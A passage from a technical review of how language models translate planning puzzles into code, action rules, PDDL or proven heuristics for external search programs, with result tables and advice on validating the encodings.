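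Borazjanizadeh and colleagues then read 50 of GPT-4's A* programs that had failed to find the optimal solution. Only 20% of the programs for puzzles such as the 8-puzzle encoded the goal correctly, perhaps because the altered puzzles had unusual goals. Only 13% of the pathfinding programs recorded the path correctly, and many left out the starting square.

In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues had the model write only the successor function and the goal test, which they plugged into a standard search algorithm. A human expert pointed out errors until the code was right. This approach solved every instance of four search problems after a few calls to the model. The methods they compared it with were less accurate and needed hundreds of thousands of calls, because they call the model at each step of every search instead of reusing the same code for all instances of a puzzle.

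Cao and colleagues replaced the expert's feedback with tests. Their system, AutoToS, first checks the goal test on a few known states. It then runs a search on example puzzles and checks for illegal transitions, functions that take too long, and functions that change the state they were given. Finally, it checks whether the successor function produces some known successors. After each failure, the model receives an example of the error and revises its code.

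With GPT-4o, this took 2.0 to 5.8 calls on average, depending on the type of problem. The final code solved every test instance in four of the five types, and an average of 93% of instances in the fifth, Sokoban. These were small and medium instances, chosen so that a simple search could finish.

The models made errors along the way that were much like the partial pour. In Blocksworld, several models forgot to check that the robot's hand was empty before it picked up a block. If the hand already held a block, the new one overwrote it, and the first block vanished from the state. In Sokoban, one model checked for walls but not for other boxes, so the player could push one box into another. That code passed the basic tests but solved none of the test puzzles.

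To catch such errors, AutoToS can also use a *partial soundness test*, a condition that every legal transition must satisfy. For Sokoban, the condition is that no two objects share a square. For jugs that start empty, a suitable condition is that at least one jug is always full or empty. The partial pour fails this test because both jugs are partly full at (1, 4). But the test would not catch code that puts exactly 4 litres into the large jug from the tap, because the small jug is still empty at (0, 4). Cao and colleagues warn that passing all the tests does not guarantee sound and complete code.

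Casual users can also take this approach. In *Writing Prolog with ChatGPT*, Cook asked ChatGPT for a program in the logic language Prolog that places five chess pieces on a 4 × 4 board so that none attacks another. The program found all 16 solutions. This puzzle has no sequence of moves to plan, but here too the model writes the program and the program does the search.

### Rules, action languages and PDDL

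The model can describe the puzzle in a language made for reasoning about actions, rather than write functions in a general programming language. The most direct test of this on water jugs is *NL2GenSym*, in which Yuan and colleagues had models write rules for SOAR. One copy of the model writes the rules, SOAR runs them, and another copy reads the log and suggests improvements.

With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced working rules for 86 of the 100 jug puzzles and Qwen Max for 91. The researchers' own simple rules solved 84. Without an example to copy, neither Qwen Max nor the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro produced any working rules. With one example, Qwen Max succeeded on 66 puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 55. The feedback also made the rules far more efficient. On the puzzles they solved, the final rules took less than twice the minimum number of steps, a tiny fraction of what the researchers'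 rules needed.

In one case, the loop produced improved rules that barred any move back to a state already visited, as the `seen` record does in breadth-first search. A few lines of standard search code would have solved all 100 puzzles. Running the rules in SOAR is also a limited test, because the rules themselves define what a pour does, so a rule that allowed partial pours would appear to succeed.

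Translating a modified version of a familiar puzzle is harder. *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) uses the missionaries and cannibals problem and 16 variants adapted from a 1998 collection by John McCarthy. In one variant, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. In another, a missionary can walk on water. The model translates each story into an *action language*, whose rules define what actions cause and what they require. In Blocksworld, for example, a single rule prevents a block from being moved while another block is on it. A reasoning program then searches for a plan, and the model revises its rules if the results look wrong.

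Ishay and Lee report that the system solved 7 of the 17 puzzles without help. OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote the rules for the system, also solved 7 when it answered directly. GPT-4 solved 5 by writing Python and 3 by answering directly. The advantage of the action language appeared when a person corrected the rules. The system then solved the other ten puzzles after an average of 3.1 corrections each, while GPT-4's direct answers did not improve even after 50 rounds of correction.

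Across these puzzles and 13 others, 42 errors remained in the final encodings. Twelve were missing rules and 13 were harmful rules, some of which added conditions that were not in the story. In the variant with two rowers, the model wrote a rule that the rowers could not be in the boat together. GPT-4's Python programs, by contrast, often solved the original puzzle instead of the variant, and some were counted as correct only because the original plan also worked for the variant.

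One of the 17 labels is wrong. Ishay and Lee list the variant with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat for three as unsolvable, and they credit both their system and o1-preview with recognising this. But 11 crossings are enough. Written as missionaries, cannibals and boat on the starting bank, the states are:

(5, 5, 1) → (5, 2, 0) → (5, 3, 1) → (5, 1, 0) → (5, 2, 1) → (2, 2, 0) → (3, 3, 1) → (0, 3, 0) → (0, 4, 1) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 2, 1) → (0, 0, 0)

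Cannibals never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries, and no crossing takes more than three people. Both scores should therefore be 6. The system's program ruled out plans only up to a fixed length, so either that length was too short or the encoding was faulty. Nobody noticed because the answer key contained the same error. A complete search with a hand-checked encoding would have exposed the error, and it would have been feasible because this puzzle has at most 72 states.

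Newer models do better at translation, but they still produce incorrect encodings that look right. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, August 2026) tested a system in which a model writes PDDL, runs a syntax checker and the planner Fast Downward, and repairs the files for up to 50 rounds. A second copy of the model checks the plan against the original story for violations. The stories name the actions but leave out their preconditions and effects, which the model has to infer.

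The test had 106 problems from four domains, including the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about moving stacked rings between pegs. A simulator with the true rules executed each plan. These results are for the model DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Method | Solved | Plan returned but wrong | No plan | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 9 | 2 | 32,800 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan review | 73 | 28 | 5 | 15,100 |
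| NL2Plan, an earlier translation system | 48 | 19 | 39 | 44,000 |
| Chain of thought | 79 | 27 | – | 7,400 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 74.5% for chain of thought. The advantage was clearest on large problems, since chain of thought never succeeded with more than 100 objects. But the earlier translation system did much worse than chain of thought, so a planner doesn't help if the translation is poor. The choice of model mattered even more, since the much smaller Qwen 3.6 35B solved only 11 problems with the same tools.

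The planner returned 104 plans, all correct for the PDDL it received, but nine failed under the true rules. A few of these failures may come from a later step, in which a model rewrites the plan in the simulator's format. That step spoiled about 2% of plans when Laule and colleagues tested it on correct PDDL. The rest must come from encodings that did not match the puzzle. They ran each combination of method, model and problem only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

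### Calling a ready-made solver

The translation is easier if a solver for the puzzle already exists, because the model only has to supply the numbers. Guo and colleagues tested this in *The Deterministic Horizon* by giving twelve models an exact breadth-first solver for their row-swapping puzzles. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models' accuracy rose from 17–42% with chain of thought to 76–94% with the solver.

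| Model | Chain of thought | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% |

The solver was exact, so Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to errors at its interface with the model, such as badly formatted requests and copying mistakes. Smaller models made more of these errors. An evaluator can avoid errors in copying the plan by sending the solver's output straight to the validator. These figures are an upper limit on the benefit of tools, because the models never had to encode the rules. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, so the gap may now be smaller.

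### Plans from the model, checks from a program

The model can also propose complete plans and leave a program to reject the bad ones. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, argues that language models are good at producing plausible plans but can't guarantee that they are correct or check them reliably. An external checker should therefore decide whether to accept each plan and report what is wrong so that the model can try again. Retrying takes time, but the checker keeps bad plans from being returned as answers.

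This argument holds however well models plan. Better models need fewer attempts, and Corrêa and colleagues' frontier models often needed only one. But the checker must be exact. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search* (2025) shows what can go wrong when a language model does the checking. In the Game of 24, a model gave its highest score to the remaining numbers 6, 9 and 10, which can't make 24, so a search guided by that score would pursue a dead end.

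A model can still be a useful critic when the rules are given only as a story and no exact checker is available. In PDDLCoder, review by a second copy of the model raised the number of solved problems from 73 to 95. But the critic also approved nine wrong plans, so its approval can't replace validation.

Even with an exact checker, this method can't show that a puzzle has no solution or that a valid plan is as short as possible. There is little reason to accept these limits for small puzzles, because the checker already contains the rules and a few more lines of code turn it into a breadth-first search. The method makes more sense for tasks too large to search exhaustively, such as Blocksworld with hundreds of blocks.

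### Heuristics from the model, search from a planner

On large tasks, the model can instead write a heuristic that helps the search choose where to look. A planner then uses that heuristic on every task in the domain. The planner still applies the true rules, so even a poor heuristic can't make it return an illegal plan. But a poor heuristic can slow the search, and if it overestimates the distance to the goal, A* may return a plan that is longer than necessary.

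*LeanPlan*, from October 2026, addresses that last problem by having the model prove that its heuristic never overestimates. The model writes both the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks proofs mechanically. The proof has to establish two conditions for all reachable states:

h(s) = 0 if s is a goal state

h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) if an action with cost c leads from s to s′

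Take any plan that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ with action costs c₁, …, cₙ. Applying the second condition at each step gives

h(s₀) ≤ c₁ + h(s₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ + h(sₙ)

The last term is 0 because sₙ is a goal, so h(s₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the lowest-cost one.

In the lift domain, Miconic, the model's heuristic was 2W + R + F, where W is the number of waiting passengers, R the number already in the lift, and F the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each passenger in the lift has to leave, and each move reaches only one floor. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger for floor 5, and two people waiting on floor 3 are also going to floor 5. The estimate is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 actions, which is also the length of the shortest plan.

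GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with a valid proof for each of the 13 test domains. Three of the domains were new and unpublished, so the model could not have seen them in public training data. On average, this took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain, after which the planner needed no more calls to the model. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks and Scorpion solved 272.

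Much of that lead came from one domain, Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Scorpion did better in five of the 13 domains. The researchers had tuned Scorpion's time settings on the test tasks, which gave it an advantage. They also ran the model only once per domain, so another run might produce better or worse heuristics.

The proof also relies on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no two blocks rest directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also found a mistake in a competition task that had been in public use since 2023. Its starting state listed a tile as both free and occupied by a robot.

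LeanPlan's proofs don't cover claims that a task is unsolvable, and they don't show that the PDDL describes the real problem. If the PDDL for a jug puzzle mistakenly allowed partial pours, LeanPlan could still prove that the two-action plan was optimal.

### Testing an encoding

An evaluator can check an encoding by running it on instances with known answers. The table shows what breadth-first search returns for three jug puzzles with a correct encoding and with four faulty ones.

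| Encoding | 3 and 5 litres, target 4 | 3 and 6 litres, target 4 | 3 and 5 litres, target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 actions | no plan | no plan |
| Allows partial pours | 2 actions | 2 actions | no plan |
| Leaves out pouring large into small | 8 actions | no plan | no plan |
| Goal test adds up both jugs | 7 actions | no plan | 2 actions |
| Capacities fixed at 3 and 5 | 6 actions | 6 actions | no plan |

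Checking only whether the first puzzle has a plan would miss all four faults. Checking the plan's length exposes three of them. The fourth encoding ignores the capacities in the question, so it gives the right answer to the famous puzzle and fails only when the numbers change. Impossible instances are particularly useful for finding unsound encodings, because an illegal action often makes an impossible goal reachable.

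The formula for the number of reachable states is another good check. For jugs of 3 and 5 litres it gives 16, but the encoding with partial pours reaches all 24 conceivable states. Symmetry can help when no such formula exists. In Cook's chess puzzle, rotating or reflecting a solution gives another solution. No rotation or reflection leaves all five different pieces in place, so the number of solutions must be a multiple of eight, and a count of 15, for example, would have to be wrong.

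A person should write the validator, or at least check it by hand. If the model writes both the search and the validator, it may misread the rules the same way in both, and the validator will then accept the partial pour.

The evaluator should also repeat the translation, with a new conversation each time, because the first draft can vary widely. Cao and colleagues ran AutoToS five times with the partial soundness test and five times without it. The test is used only after the first draft, yet GPT-4o's first Blocksworld code solved an average of 100% of instances in one set of runs and 52% in the other.

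If a model writes one encoding that solves 1,000 jug puzzles, that is strong evidence for the encoding but only one successful translation by the model. Showing with 95% confidence that the model translates the puzzle correctly more than 90% of the time requires 29 separate translations without a failure. Disagreement between the translations' answers can reveal a fault, but agreement is weaker evidence because an ambiguous sentence may mislead the model in the same way every time.

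The report should sort each translation into categories like those in PDDLCoder: the code doesn't run, it runs but finds no plan, it finds a plan that fails under the true rules, or it finds a plan that works. It should count impossible puzzles separately, because "no plan" is the right answer for them. Plans that fail under the true rules deserve the most attention, because a user can see that a program has crashed but may well trust a wrong plan from a search that guarantees its results.
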